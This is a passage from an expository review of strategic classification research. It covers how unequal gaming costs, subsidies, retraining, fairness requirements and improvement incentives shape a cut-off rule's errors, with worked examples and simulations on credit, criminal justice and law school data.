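Members of group A are qualified if their honest score is at least τ_A, and members of group B if theirs is at least τ_B, where τ_B ≤ τ_A. Hu and colleagues allow a lower threshold for group B because past disadvantage can make a group's scores understate its members' ability. The institution knows both thresholds and both cost functions, but it must publish one cut-off σ for everyone.

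If only group A applied, the perfect cut-off would be the highest score that someone exactly at τ_A is willing to reach. For group B, it would be the highest score that someone exactly at τ_B is willing to reach. In symbols,

σ_A = *c*_A⁻¹(*c*_A(τ_A) + 1) and σ_B = *c*_B⁻¹(*c*_B(τ_B) + 1).

Since someone at group A's bar starts at least as high as someone at group B's and can climb more easily, σ_B is never above σ_A. Every sensible cut-off lies between the two. With a cut-off below σ_B, the institution could raise it to σ_B and keep out more unqualified people without losing anyone qualified. With a cut-off above σ_A, it could lower it to σ_A and let in more qualified people without admitting anyone unqualified.

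A cut-off in the range is no higher than σ_A, so every qualified member of group A can reach it, and group A has no false negatives. It is also no lower than σ_B, so no unqualified member of group B can reach it, and group B has no false positives. Any false positives are therefore in group A, and any false negatives are in group B.

In one of the paper's examples, *c*_A(*x*) = 3*x*, *c*_B(*x*) = 4*x*, τ_A = 0.4 and τ_B = 0.3. The sensible cut-offs run from 0.55 to 0.733. With a cut-off of 0.64, the effective cut-off is about 0.31 for group A and 0.39 for group B. Members of group B therefore need a higher honest score than members of group A, even though the threshold for being qualified is lower in group B.

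Hu and colleagues extend the result to rules that use several features, when costs are linear. People then put their effort into whichever feature raises their score most for its cost, and the errors again favour group A.

Where the institution ends up within the range depends on its losses. Let *p*_A and *p*_B be the groups' shares of applicants, *C*_FP and *C*_FN the penalties for each type of error, and ℓ_A(σ) and ℓ_B(σ) the two effective cut-offs. The institution chooses σ to minimise

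*C*_FP × *p*_A × P_A(ℓ_A(σ) ≤ *x* < τ_A) + *C*_FN × *p*_B × P_B(τ_B ≤ *x* < ℓ_B(σ)),

where P_A and P_B are probabilities within each group. In the worked example with reaches of 10 and zero, the earlier lender, which minds defaults more than lost customers, would choose 70 and reject qualified people without reach. The charity with the emergency grants would choose 60.

The most accurate cut-off also depends on the shape of the cost functions. Hu and colleagues study the case where the groups are equally large, false positives and false negatives are equally bad, scores are uniform and group A's costs are a fixed fraction of group B's. If each extra point costs the same, every cut-off in the range gives the same total error, as in the worked example. If each extra point costs less as scores rise, raising the cut-off lifts group B's effective cut-off by more than group A's, and so turns away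 more qualified people than unqualified ones. The most accurate cut-off is therefore σ_B, where every error is a false positive in group A. If each extra point costs more as scores rise, the most accurate cut-off is σ_A, where every error is a false negative in group B.

The model's result depends heavily on some of its assumptions. One is that group B's bar is no higher than group A's. If τ_B were 0.5 in the numerical example, σ_B would be 0.75, which is above σ_A, and the two groups' errors would be swapped. Another is that an honest score shows perfectly who is qualified. Real scores are less reliable, so a real rule makes both kinds of error in both groups. If one group could game more easily, that would then change the mix of errors in each group but wouldn't limit each group to one kind.

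The institution in the model also knows everyone's costs. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) reports that most work in the field still assumes full knowledge on both sides, and that the current rule can change what gaming costs later. An institution that misjudged the costs could choose a cut-off outside the sensible range and make avoidable errors in both groups.

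Finally, all responses in the model are gaming. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes gaming as the main focus of research on unequal costs. Hu and colleagues argue that unequal costs could be an even bigger problem when people respond by really improving, because the gap between the groups would then look justified.

### When subsidies make both groups worse off

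Since the errors come from unequal costs, one remedy is to subsidize the disadvantaged group's costs. Whether the subsidy benefits that group depends on how the institution then sets its cut-off.

Suppose the institution in the worked example sets the cut-off at 60, so that every qualified person gets in without gaming. It then pays for coaching that gives the half of applicants without reach a reach of 10, the same as the other half. Now that everyone has the same reach, it can raise the cut-off to 70 and make no errors. But no applicant gains. People with honest scores from 50 to 60 who used to game their way in lose their places, and everyone from 60 to 70 must now game to get in. If the cut-off had been 70 from the start, the same coaching would have helped qualified people who had no reach and scored below 70, because they could then get in.

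Hu and colleagues prove that both groups can be harmed even when the institution picks the subsidy and cut-off that suit it best. Their main example has *c*_A(*x*) = 8√*x* + *x* and *c*_B(*x*) = 12√*x*, bars of 0.4 and 0.3, equally large groups and uniform scores. The institution treats both errors as equally bad and counts the money it spends on the subsidy.

| | No subsidy | Institution pays 44% of group B's costs |
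|---|---|---|
| Posted cut-off | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Unqualified people accepted (group A) | honest scores from 0.272 to 0.4 | none |
| Qualified people rejected (group B) | none | honest scores from 0.3 to 0.348 |
| Errors as a share of all applicants | 6.4% | 2.4% |

The subsidy lets more of group B reach a strict cut-off, so setting one harms the institution less. The institution therefore raises the cut-off, which hurts group B more than the subsidy helps it. A member of group B with an honest score of 0.4 used to get in without gaming. After the subsidy, getting in costs that person about 71% of what acceptance is worth. Group A also loses, since its unqualified members no longer get in and its qualified members near the cut-off must spend more.

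The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often. Hu and colleagues give two more examples to show that it isn't a rare exception. In one, the institution considers false negatives twice as bad as false positives, and the subsidy still leaves both groups worse off. The harm is tiny, though, since the institution pays only 0.6% of group B's costs and the cut-off moves from 0.55 to 0.552. With a flat payment instead of a percentage, Hu and colleagues find a weaker result, in which some individuals gain but both groups lose on average.

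An institution can avoid the problem by promising not to move its cut-off. Group B then benefits from the subsidy, but the institution gives up much of the accuracy that made the subsidy attractive. The paper also shows that in some cases the institution and both groups, on average, would prefer that nobody could game.

*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) presents a more accurate way to train models against gaming, but reports that such models can wrongly reject some people and that nobody has found an adequate solution.

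### Why retraining settles on a worse rule

In Hu and colleagues' model, the institution makes errors even though it knows how each group will respond. In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik study an institution that sees only a score and can't tell how much of it comes from gaming. People differ in their "natural action", meaning what they would do with no reason to impress anyone, and in their gaming ability. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. In their model, showing the data to more observers can also make it less informative for those who already use it. For example, if landlords began to check credit scores, the scores could become less useful to lenders.

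Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how an institution should use such data. Let η be a person's honest score and γ their gaming ability. The institution sees a score *x* and gives the person an amount *y* = β*x* + β₀, such as a credit limit, where β is the weight it puts on the score. It wants *y* to be as close as possible to η. People respond to the weight by raising their scores to

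*x* = η + *m*βγ,

where *m* measures how easy the score is to manipulate in general. Because γ varies, the institution can't simply subtract the inflation, and a high score may mean a high honest score or a talent for gaming.

Suppose η and γ are unrelated, each has a variance of 1, and *m* = 1. The institution first trains its rule on data from before anyone gamed, when the score equals η, so it sets a weight of 1. People respond by gaming, which makes the score less reliable. If the institution now retrains, the weight that best fits the new data is 1/(1 + β²), where β is the weight people were responding to, so the new weight is 0.5. People then have less to gain, so they game less, and the next retraining gives a weight of 0.8. Further rounds give about 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68. The cut-off rules in the earlier retraining example kept rising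 and falling, but here people respond gradually to the weight, and the swings die out.

At 0.68, the institution is making the best use of the data it has. Yet Frankel and Kartik prove that it would do better to commit in advance to a lower weight, here 0.59, and refuse to change it. They split the average squared error into two parts. One comes from gaming, which makes the score less informative, and the other from failing to make the best use of the score. In this example, the formulas give:

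| Rule | Weight on the score | Error from gaming | Error from poor use of the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained before anyone gamed | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Retrained until it settles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Committed in advance | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The totals use the best β₀ the institution can set for each weight. The rule trained before anyone gamed is no better than ignoring the score. Retraining removes most of the error, and commitment removes about 9% of what is left.

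Commitment helps because each round of retraining takes people's current gaming as given, without accounting for how a lower weight would reduce gaming and make the next set of scores more informative. A weight of 0.68 already fits the current data best, so cutting it slightly barely worsens the fit, while the gain from reduced gaming is immediate.

An institution that promises to use a weight of 0.59 will find the promise hard to keep. Once people have adjusted to that weight, their scores are more reliable, and refitting the model would give a weight of 0.74. An institution that retrains on a schedule will therefore drift back to 0.68. Competition also makes the lower weight hard to maintain, because a single small lender can't change how much borrowers game and only loses by using their scores less than its rivals do. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could improve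 accuracy in such markets.

The lower weight also changes who gets too much or too little. Someone whose gaming ability is one unit above average gets 0.47 too much under the retrained rule and 0.35 too much under the committed one. But someone with average gaming ability and an honest score one unit above average gets 0.32 too little under the retrained rule and 0.41 too little under the committed one. Commitment makes the rule more accurate on average, but it increases the error for people with high honest scores and average gaming ability.

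The gain from commitment can be much larger if the best gamers tend to have the lowest honest scores, as might happen when sellers of poor products buy fake reviews. In the most extreme case, the retrained rule is barely better than ignoring the data, while the committed rule is almost perfect. All these results assume that rules and responses are linear and that giving too much is as bad as giving too little, so they don't show directly how a yes-or-no rule would trade false positives against false negatives.

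### Giving less weight to what is easy to game

Most institutions use several features, and some are easier to game than others. Frankel and Kartik suggest cutting the weight most on the features that are easiest to manipulate. A credit score might then rely more on the length of a person's credit history and less on how much of their credit they are using.

This could also help where places are limited and the institution cannot move its cut-off. In an example by Sahoo and Wager, a decision-maker has places for 30% of applicants and wants people with high honest values on the first of two features. Half the applicants are "naturals", with high honest values on both features, and half are "gamers", with lower honest values on both. Gamers can change the first feature with about a thousandth of the effort naturals need, but both groups find the second hard to change.

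A rule trained on data from people who had no reason to game relies on the first feature and gives naturals only 35% of the places. The best rule gives them 69%. It puts most of its weight on the second feature, which is a less direct measure of what the decision-maker wants but much harder to fake. Gaming probably explains little of the remaining shortfall, because the random noise the model adds to every result is large compared with the gap between the groups.

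Reweighting works here because the second feature carries much of the same information as the first. If the only features that are hard to fake are poor predictors of qualification, relying on them prevents errors from gaming but introduces others because the classifier has too little information. It can also hurt qualified people whose strengths show up mainly in the feature given less weight.

The advice reverses when the institution values the ability to game. A student who can work out how to prepare for an admissions test may also do well in later exams. Frankel and Kartik consider an institution that cares partly about gaming ability and partly about the honest score. With *m* = 1 and the two traits unrelated, the institution should use a higher weight than retraining would give if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what it is looking for.

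Sahoo and Wager find something similar in a simulation based on the records of 14,915 American students. They assume that richer students can raise their grades more easily than poorer ones, but that everyone can raise their test scores equally easily. When the college wants students who will stay enrolled for longer, which richer students tended to do, the best rule gives grades a high weight and favours richer students. This rule may serve the college's aim very well, but it rewards the unequal ability to raise grades, which the other models treat as a source of error.

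## Models of fairness requirements when people respond

When groups differ in how far they can change their scores, a rule makes different errors on each group even if it treats every score alike. To prevent such differences, an institution may add a fairness requirement, a condition that its decisions must meet across groups or between individuals. Researchers devised most of these requirements for settings where people don't respond to the rule. When people do respond, a requirement that held in the training data may fail, and trying to meet it may change how people behave.

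### Four meanings of fairness

Three common criteria compare groups. Demographic parity, or equal acceptance rates, requires the rule to accept the same share of each group. The equal error rates criterion requires each group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, requires only equal false negative rates. Predictive parity requires precision to be the same in each group, so that acceptance is equally good evidence that a person is qualified, whichever group they belong to. The fourth criterion, individual fairness, instead requires an institution to treat similar people similarly.

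The earlier example, in which half of people have a reach of 10 and half have none, shows how far the group criteria can disagree. If the two halves are treated as groups, the results are:

| | Cut-off 60, with reach | Cut-off 60, without reach | Cut-off 70, with reach | Cut-off 70, without reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
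| False negative rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Precision | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A cut-off of 70 satisfies predictive parity, even though all its errors fall on one group. A cut-off of 60 satisfies equality of opportunity but fails the other group criteria.

Some of the criteria conflict even if nobody games. Let π be the share of a group that is qualified, TPR the share of its qualified members whom the rule accepts, and FPR its false positive rate. Then

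precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

The lender in the first example had the same error rates for two pools of applicants, but its precision was 90% for one and 63% for the other, which had fewer qualified people. If those pools were two groups, equal error rates would guarantee unequal precision. Two results from 2016 and 2017 showed that this conflict is unavoidable, except in special cases, whenever π differs between groups. Gaming can't remove the conflict because it leaves π unchanged.

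### The social gap

None of the group criteria counts what people spend to get accepted. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* measures this with the social gap, the difference between two groups' social burdens:

G(*f*) = B₊,b(*f*) − B₊,a(*f*),

where B₊,g(*f*) is the average burden on qualified members of group g, and b is the disadvantaged group.

The gap can come from unequal costs. Suppose qualified people in both groups have the same spread of scores, but every change costs group b κ times as much. Group b's burden is then κ times group a's, and the gap is (κ − 1) × B₊,a. The burden never falls as the cut-off rises, so the gap never falls either. When κ = 2, the gap equals group a's burden. In the example with evenly spread scores, that burden rises from 0.03 at a cut-off of 65 to 0.50 at 80.

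Meeting a standard can take more effort for one group than another, even under a policy that treats everyone identically. Many American universities let academics of either sex pause the countdown to their tenure decision after a child is born. The policy widened the gap between the shares of men and women who got tenure. This may be because women did more of the childcare, so men got more research done during the pause.

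The gap can also arise when costs are equal, if qualified members of group b tend to have lower scores. An employer might count grammatical mistakes in job applications because careless people make more of them, but careful people writing in a second language make them too. Suppose each point costs α, and 40% of group b's qualified members are below the cut-off, compared with 25% of group a's. Raising the cut-off by a point adds 0.40α to group b's average burden and 0.25α to group a's, so the gap widens by 0.15α. The gap keeps widening as the cut-off rises if, at every possible cut-off, a larger share of qualified members is below it in group b than in group a. If costs aren't linear, the proof also requires that an extra point costs people who start lower at least as much as people who start higher.

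How long the gap keeps growing depends on the measure of harm. Social burden includes the increasing effort that acceptance would require of people who have already given up. If we instead count only what qualified people lose, either in effort or by missing out, the gap may not keep growing. In the example where group b needs double the effort, the gap in losses reaches 0.06 at a cut-off of 70 and stays there, because each further point on the cut-off shuts out the same number of qualified people from both groups.

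### Why a fair rule can become the less fair one

Estornell and colleagues compare two cut-off rules trained on data from before anyone games. The ordinary rule maximises accuracy, while the fair rule gives up some accuracy to reduce the gap between two groups' acceptance rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. Neither rule uses group membership to make decisions. A fairness reversal occurs if the fair rule has the larger gap once people game both rules. This can happen even if both groups game equally well.

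Suppose that groups A and B are equally large and that honest scores in the whole population run evenly from 0 to 100. Group A's share of people rises with the score, so that it makes up 30% of people at a score of 30 and 70% at a score of 70. People at 60 or above are qualified. At a cut-off of *t*, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is

2 × (*t*/100) × (1 − *t*/100).

The gap is zero at a cut-off of 0, where everyone gets in, rises to a peak of 50 percentage points at a cut-off of 50, and returns to zero at 100. Raising the cut-off towards 50 widens the gap because it mainly excludes members of group B. Raising it further narrows the gap because it then mainly excludes members of group A.

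The ordinary cut-off is 60, with a gap of 48 points. Suppose the institution wants a gap of no more than 32 points. Cut-offs of 20 and 80 would both achieve that, but 20 misclassifies 40% of people and 80 misclassifies only 20%, so it chooses 80. Then people start to game:

| Reach | Ordinary rule: effective cut-off | Ordinary rule: gap | Fair rule: effective cut-off | Fair rule: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
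| 0 | 60 | 48 points | 80 | 32 points |
| 10 | 50 | 50 points | 70 | 42 points |
| 20 | 40 | 48 points | 60 | 48 points |
| 30 | 30 | 42 points | 50 | 50 points |
| 40 | 20 | 32 points | 40 | 48 points |

The fair rule had narrowed the gap by rejecting people with scores from 60 to 80, about 70% of whom belong to group A. These people are closest to the new cut-off, so they are the first to get back in by gaming. Under the ordinary rule, they are accepted without gaming. The people who gain from gaming under that rule have lower scores, and once reach is large, most of them belong to group B.

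In this example, the reversal begins when reach passes 20 and lasts until everyone can get past both cut-offs. In general, the proof guarantees a reversal for any gaming budget that brings the fair rule's effective cut-off to or below the peak, unless both rules accept everyone. Here that means a reach of 30 or more, but the reversal can begin a little earlier, while the two effective cut-offs are on opposite sides of the peak. Below a reach of 20, the fair rule remains the fairer of the two, though a reach of 10 already widens its gap from 32 to 42 points.

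No reversal can occur if the fair rule is the more lenient one. A lower cut-off can have a smaller gap than a higher one only if it lies below the peak, and gaming then lowers its effective cut-off further, to where the gap is smaller still. The ordinary rule's effective cut-off remains higher and keeps the larger gap. If the institution had posted a cut-off of 20, a reach of 10 would have reduced its gap from 32 points to 18. This is why, as Estornell and colleagues prove, some range of budgets produces a reversal if and only if the fair rule is stricter than the ordinary one.

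Whether the fair rule is stricter depends on the data. The theorem assumes that group A's share of people is below its overall share up to some score and above it from then on, which gives the gap a single peak at that score. If the most accurate cut-off lies above the peak, group A is over-represented among people who only just qualify for acceptance. There is then a range of weights on fairness for which the best fair rule is stricter. (The theorem as printed places the most accurate cut-off where a person's chance of being qualified equals the overall share of qualified people, but the proof puts it at one half.)

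The gap in true positive rates peaks at the score where group A's share of people with that score equals its share of all qualified people. For false positive rates, the match is with its share of all unqualified people. The result also requires that group membership add no information about qualification beyond the score. This is a demanding condition, because people with the same score often have different chances of being qualified in different groups.

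The results are weaker for rules that use several features. If the ordinary rule would also accept everyone the fair rule accepts, some pattern of gaming costs produces a reversal, but that pattern may not be realistic. For linear rules, Estornell and colleagues also prove a version of this result in which the cost depends on how far people move their features. They tested how often reversals occur on real data sets.

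A reversal doesn't mean that the ordinary rule is good. With a reach of 40, its gap is smaller because it accepts 80% of everyone, and half of those it accepts are unqualified. The fair rule accepts 60%, of whom a third are unqualified. The fair rule is at least as accurate as the ordinary one at any reach of 10 or more, so an institution that tracked only accuracy might not notice that its fair rule had become less fair. If the institution knew that people had a reach of 10, it could bring the gap back to 32 points by posting a cutoff of 90, but this would increase the social burden.

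### Hiding the fairness requirement

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, argue that keeping a fairness requirement secret does harm of its own, though an institution might do so to stop people exploiting the rule. They compare a public requirement with a hidden one when cut-offs differ by group. People who don't know about the requirement assume that everyone faces the same cut-off. The paper proves that fewer qualified people are accepted on average than when the requirement is public, and that gaming places a greater burden on both groups.

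Suppose the cut-off is 70 for one group and 60 for the other, but this is kept secret and everyone believes it is 65. A qualified member of the first group who would score 62 without gaming raises her score to 65 and is rejected, although she could have reached 70. Secrecy has therefore caused a false negative. A member of the second group who would also score 62 games his way up to 65 too, but his effort is wasted because 62 was enough to get in.

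For a given pair of cut-offs, the first result holds because everyone who knows the cut-off and can reach it at a worthwhile cost does so, and a mistaken belief can only make some of them miss. The same mistakes keep out unqualified people, but the paper's measure of welfare counts only the qualified people who get in. A lender that loses heavily on defaults might still prefer secrecy. The result on costs is less clear. Lv and colleagues attribute the extra cost to unnecessary and repeated attempts, but someone who aims too low once and then gives up spends less than reaching the real cut-off would have required.

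Keeping the requirement secret also doesn't prevent the reversal in the previous example, because people there respond to the posted cut-off of 80 and don't need to know why the institution chose it. To stop them, the institution would have to hide the cut-off itself.

As a compromise, the paper proposes that the institution publish a list of possible fairness requirements without revealing which one it uses. People apply repeatedly and update their beliefs after each decision. The paper proves that they eventually learn which requirement is in use if the possible requirements lead to decisions they can tell apart, which suggests that any protection secrecy provides should fade. In its simulations, this happened only slightly. At the slowest of four learning rates, the gap in acceptance rates rose from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after forty, while the measure of qualified people accepted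 rose from 0.545 to 0.573.

### Similar people on either side of a cut-off

A rule can satisfy a group fairness criterion and still treat two nearly identical people very differently. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) define individual fairness as a limit on such differences. The chances of acceptance for two people with features *x*₁ and *x*₂ may differ by at most *M* times the distance between *x*₁ and *x*₂, where *M* is a constant chosen in advance. They set a similar limit on the difference in what the two people spend on gaming.

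A fixed cut-off breaks both limits, whatever *M* is. Suppose the cut-off is 70 and the reach is 10. Someone with an honest score of 60 spends the full value of acceptance to reach 70 and is accepted. Someone with an honest score of 59.9 would have to spend more than acceptance is worth, so she spends nothing and is rejected. Their chances of acceptance differ by 1, and so does their spending. Even if *M* is large enough to allow those differences between people 0.1 points apart, the limits will still be broken for someone whose score is closer to 60.

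The jump in acceptance would exist even without gaming, since any fixed cut-off has people just above and just below it. Gaming moves that jump from the posted cut-off to the effective one. Gaming also creates the jump in spending, and the people who only just get in spend the most.

As a remedy, Zuo and Khalili propose drawing the cut-off at random. In their model, people respond to the cut-off after it is drawn, and fairness concerns the average over all possible draws. Suppose the institution draws a cut-off evenly from 65 to 75. Someone with an honest score of 59 then has a 40% chance of acceptance, and someone at 61 has a 60% chance. Each point between 55 and 65 adds 10 percentage points, so the chance of acceptance no longer jumps. Zuo and Khalili prove that both forms of individual fairness hold if no single cut-off or narrow range of cut-offs is too likely.

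Randomness makes the rule less accurate. If people at 60 or above are qualified, a fixed cut-off of 70 makes no errors, while the random one misclassifies 2.5% of people on average, half of them false positives and half false negatives. If the chance of acceptance may rise by only 5 percentage points per point of score, the cut-off must be drawn from 60 to 80, which doubles the errors to 5%. To find the most accurate distribution that meets a chosen limit, Zuo and Khalili divide the range of cut-offs into bins and solve a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. They can also require equal acceptance rates, but each group then needs its own distribution of cut-offs.

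This kind of fairness exists only before the draw. If one draw applies to everyone, two similar people can still receive different decisions. If each person gets a separate draw, even two identical people can, and a rejected applicant may find that harder to accept than a fixed rule.

A stricter definition of fairness requires the same decision for any two people within a set distance of each other. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, point out that this creates a new way to game the rule, because a rejected person can be accepted by becoming similar enough to someone who already was. How people respond then depends on who else has been accepted, which the standard model leaves out. Taken literally, the definition is also hard to satisfy. If scores run continuously from 0 to 100, a chain of close neighbours links the lowest score to the highest, so everyone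 must receive the same decision.

### When incentives change who is qualified

In all these models, π stays fixed because people change only the information the rule uses. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, by the political scientists Elizabeth Penn and John Patty, studies what happens when people change the fact being judged. Each person decides whether to comply with a requirement, such as paying their taxes in full. Complying has a private cost *c*, which varies from person to person. The institution then sees a noisy signal of what the person did and makes a favourable or unfavourable decision. The difference in value between the two decisions is *r*, which Penn and Patty call the stakes.

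Compliance raises the chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR, so a person complies if

*c* ≤ *r* × (TPR − FPR).

The share of a group that complies, π, therefore depends on the rule and on the stakes. The institution can use this to avoid the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity. It first equalises the error rates, adding randomness to its decisions where necessary. It then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of each group complies. When both groups have the same error rates and the same π, they must also have the same precision.

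In one of Penn and Patty's examples, costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, centred on 0 in group X and on 1 in group Y. Suppose the rule makes a favourable decision for 80% of those who comply and 30% of those who don't. Different stakes then give these results:

| | Share of X that complies | Share of Y that complies | Precision in X | Precision in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
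| Stakes of 2 for both groups | 84% | 50% | 93% | 73% |
| Stakes of 2 for X and 4 for Y | 84% | 84% | 93% | 93% |

The second row satisfies both criteria, but the same decision now matters twice as much to a member of group Y. One in five people who comply still gets an unfavourable decision in each group, so the error rates are equal, but each of these errors harms a member of group Y twice as much.

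The institution can raise the stakes with a larger reward or a heavier penalty. In the model, both have the same effect on behaviour, because people respond only to the difference between the two outcomes. But a larger reward benefits group Y, while a heavier penalty disadvantages it further. Governments already vary consequences in both ways, through means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income.

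Penn and Patty prove that equal compliance requires unequal stakes when one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution, as in this example. If the two cost distributions cross, some common level of stakes makes compliance equal. Suppose group X's costs are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and group Y's on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. With stakes of 4 for both groups, 84% of each comply. But if group Y's costs are centred on −1, the distributions cross only at a negative cost. The institution could then equalise compliance with equal stakes only by punishing compliance, which would reduce it to 16% in both groups. Without any incentive, 50% of X and 84% of Y would comply.

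The theorem shows that a solution exists, but not that it is a good one. The rule constructed in the proof makes a favourable decision for half of the people who don't comply, which few tax offices would accept. The approach also can't work for facts that are already settled, such as a criminal record or a medical diagnosis.

This result depends above all on people responding by complying. If members of group Y could fake the signal instead, doubling the stakes would double what they were willing to spend on gaming. The share of the group that is qualified would stay the same, and the extra gaming could add false positives.

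### When people improve instead of gaming

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can each game, improve or do nothing. Improving costs more than gaming but tends to raise the score further, and it always makes the person qualified. The score gain from either action is partly random.

The model produces three patterns of behaviour. If improving takes little enough effort, people far below the cut-off do nothing, those somewhat closer improve, and those just below it game, since they need only a small boost. If improving takes a great deal of effort, nobody improves. Between these extremes, people fairly far below the cut-off game in the hope of a lucky boost, those closer improve, and those closest game. The cut-off affects which scores lead to which response, but the pattern depends only on how much effort improving and gaming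 take and how effective they are.

A simplified case without randomness shows why strictness matters. Suppose that gaming adds up to 10 points and uses up a fifth of the value of acceptance, while improving adds up to 30 points and uses up three tenths of that value. Honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and people at 60 or above are already qualified.

| Posted cut-off | Who games | Who improves | False positives | Newly qualified |
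|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 to 60 | 30 to 50 | 10% | 20% |
| 70 | 60 to 70 | 40 to 60 | 0% | 20% |
| 80 | 70 to 80 | 50 to 70 | 0% | 10% |

When the cut-off moves from 60 to 70, people from 50 to 60 can no longer get in by gaming, so they improve and turn from false positives into true positives. People from 30 to 40 give up, because even improving would no longer get them in. Whether more people improve overall depends on how many are in each range. A cut-off of 80 mostly creates more work for people who were already qualified.

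Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove, under several conditions on scores and costs, that an institution that anticipates people's responses sets a higher cut-off than one that doesn't. Fewer unqualified people then game, and more people improve if the cost of improving is low enough. But more of the qualified people also have to game, which is the burden that *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* describes. The benefit also depends on the assumption that improving always works. When the gain in score is random, someone who has become qualified can still score below the cut-off and become a false negative.

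Fairness requirements can also weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show that this can happen when an institution uses a separate cut-off for each group and meets its requirement by raising the advantaged group's cut-off and lowering the disadvantaged group's. The advantaged group then has more reason to improve. If the disadvantaged group's cut-off falls from 70 to 60 in the example, people from 50 to 60 switch from improving to gaming. They still get in, so the acceptance rate looks better, but they remain unqualified. The result also assumes that a stricter cut-off would have led more people to improve. Where a cut-off is so high that most people have given up, lowering it can give them more reason to improve.

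A lenient fair rule therefore avoids the reversal that Estornell and colleagues describe, but may leave more people unqualified in the group it is meant to help. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh suggest testing the fairness requirement on how people are likely to behave once the rule is in place, instead of on old records. Improvement can then close part of the gap, so the institution doesn't need to lower the disadvantaged group's cut-off as far. Their analysis assumes that both groups find improving equally hard. If the same effort raised a disadvantaged person's score by only 15 points, a cut-off of 70 would lead people scoring 55 to 60 to improve and those scoring 40 to 55 to give up.

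## Simulated gaming on data sets and screening software

How much damage gaming does depends on how scores, groups and outcomes are related in a real population, which theory can't determine. Researchers therefore take existing records or working software, change the inputs the way they assume people would, and count the results. No real applicants or fraudsters take part, so the response is always assumed, even when the data or software is real.

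### Credit scores and the burden on Black and white borrowers

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* applies its measures of burden to 301,536 American credit scores from a 2007 Federal Reserve report. The scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and lenders typically required a score of 58 for their best rates. A borrower counts as unqualified if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt during the following 18 to 24 months.

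Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Any cut-off would exclude at least as large a share of the Black borrowers who repaid as of the white ones. The paper's theorem about the social gap requires this pattern.

To model how people respond, the paper first assumes that raising a score by one point costs everyone the same amount, α. A group's burden is then α times the average number of points its qualified members need to reach the cut-off. The paper calculates the gap between the groups' burdens for cut-offs from 0 to 100 and several values of α, and finds that it always widens as the cut-off rises. The paper then assumes that each point costs Black borrowers more, because people can reduce their debts by earning more and Black Americans earn less on average. Under this assumption, the gap widens faster as the cut-off rises.

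An invented example shows how the two disadvantages combine. Suppose that qualified Black borrowers need 12 more points on average to reach some cut-off, and qualified white borrowers need 5. If each point costs everyone α, the gap in average cost is 12α − 5α = 7α. If each point costs Black borrowers 2α and white borrowers still α, the gap is 24α − 5α = 19α, almost three times as large.

The direction of the result comes from real data, but its size depends on α, which the paper assumes rather than measures. The case also measures burden rather than errors, so it doesn't show how many qualified borrowers a stricter lender would turn away. The scores may also already reflect gaming, since the paper notes that creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines just to improve their scores.

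### How often a fair rule becomes the less fair one

Estornell and colleagues looked for fairness reversals in three data sets often used in fairness research. One records whether criminal defendants reoffended, another whether law students passed the bar exam, and the third whether communities had high crime. In each data set, the groups differ by race, and a positive decision is the one people would want.

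The first experiments used cut-off rules based on a single feature. Four features from each data set and three measures of fairness gave 36 combinations. In 30 of them, the fair cut-off was stricter than the ordinary one, which, by the paper's theorem, leads to a reversal. In the other six, the most accurate cut-off was below the point where the gap between groups peaks, or the fair rule accepted everyone, or the groups hardly differed at any cut-off.

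The count covers combinations where some amount of gaming, however large, would cause a reversal, so it doesn't show that five in six fair rules backfire. The 36 combinations also aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose features for the crime data that had a clear gap between groups and a strong link to the outcome.

The researchers then trained rules on all the features that have a natural order, such as counts and grades. The ordinary rules were logistic regressions, support vector machines and neural networks, and the fair versions came from two published methods. Simulated people could change any feature, as long as the straight-line distance between their old and new feature values stayed within a limit, which the researchers gradually raised.

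Reversals were common on the law school and crime data for every combination of fairness measure, type of classifier and training method. On the reoffending data, they were infrequent according to the main text and absent according to the supplement. Estornell and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because the features that predict reoffending are less closely tied to race than the predictive features in the other two data sets. The people who gain from gaming would then be a mix of both groups, and the gap between the groups would change less.

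Whenever gaming made the fair rule less fair than the ordinary one, it also made the fair rule more accurate than the ordinary one, as the theory predicts when there is enough gaming. But one theorem about linear rules requires the fair and ordinary versions to weight each feature in the same direction, and this was approximately true for only five of the nine linear rules tested.

Some of the features used in the tests are hard or impossible for one person to change, such as a defendant's number of juvenile offences, or a community's average rent and share of two-parent households. The tests show that real data often have the pattern that makes a reversal possible, but they don't show whether people could change these features enough to cause one.

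### Training for perfectly rational gaming

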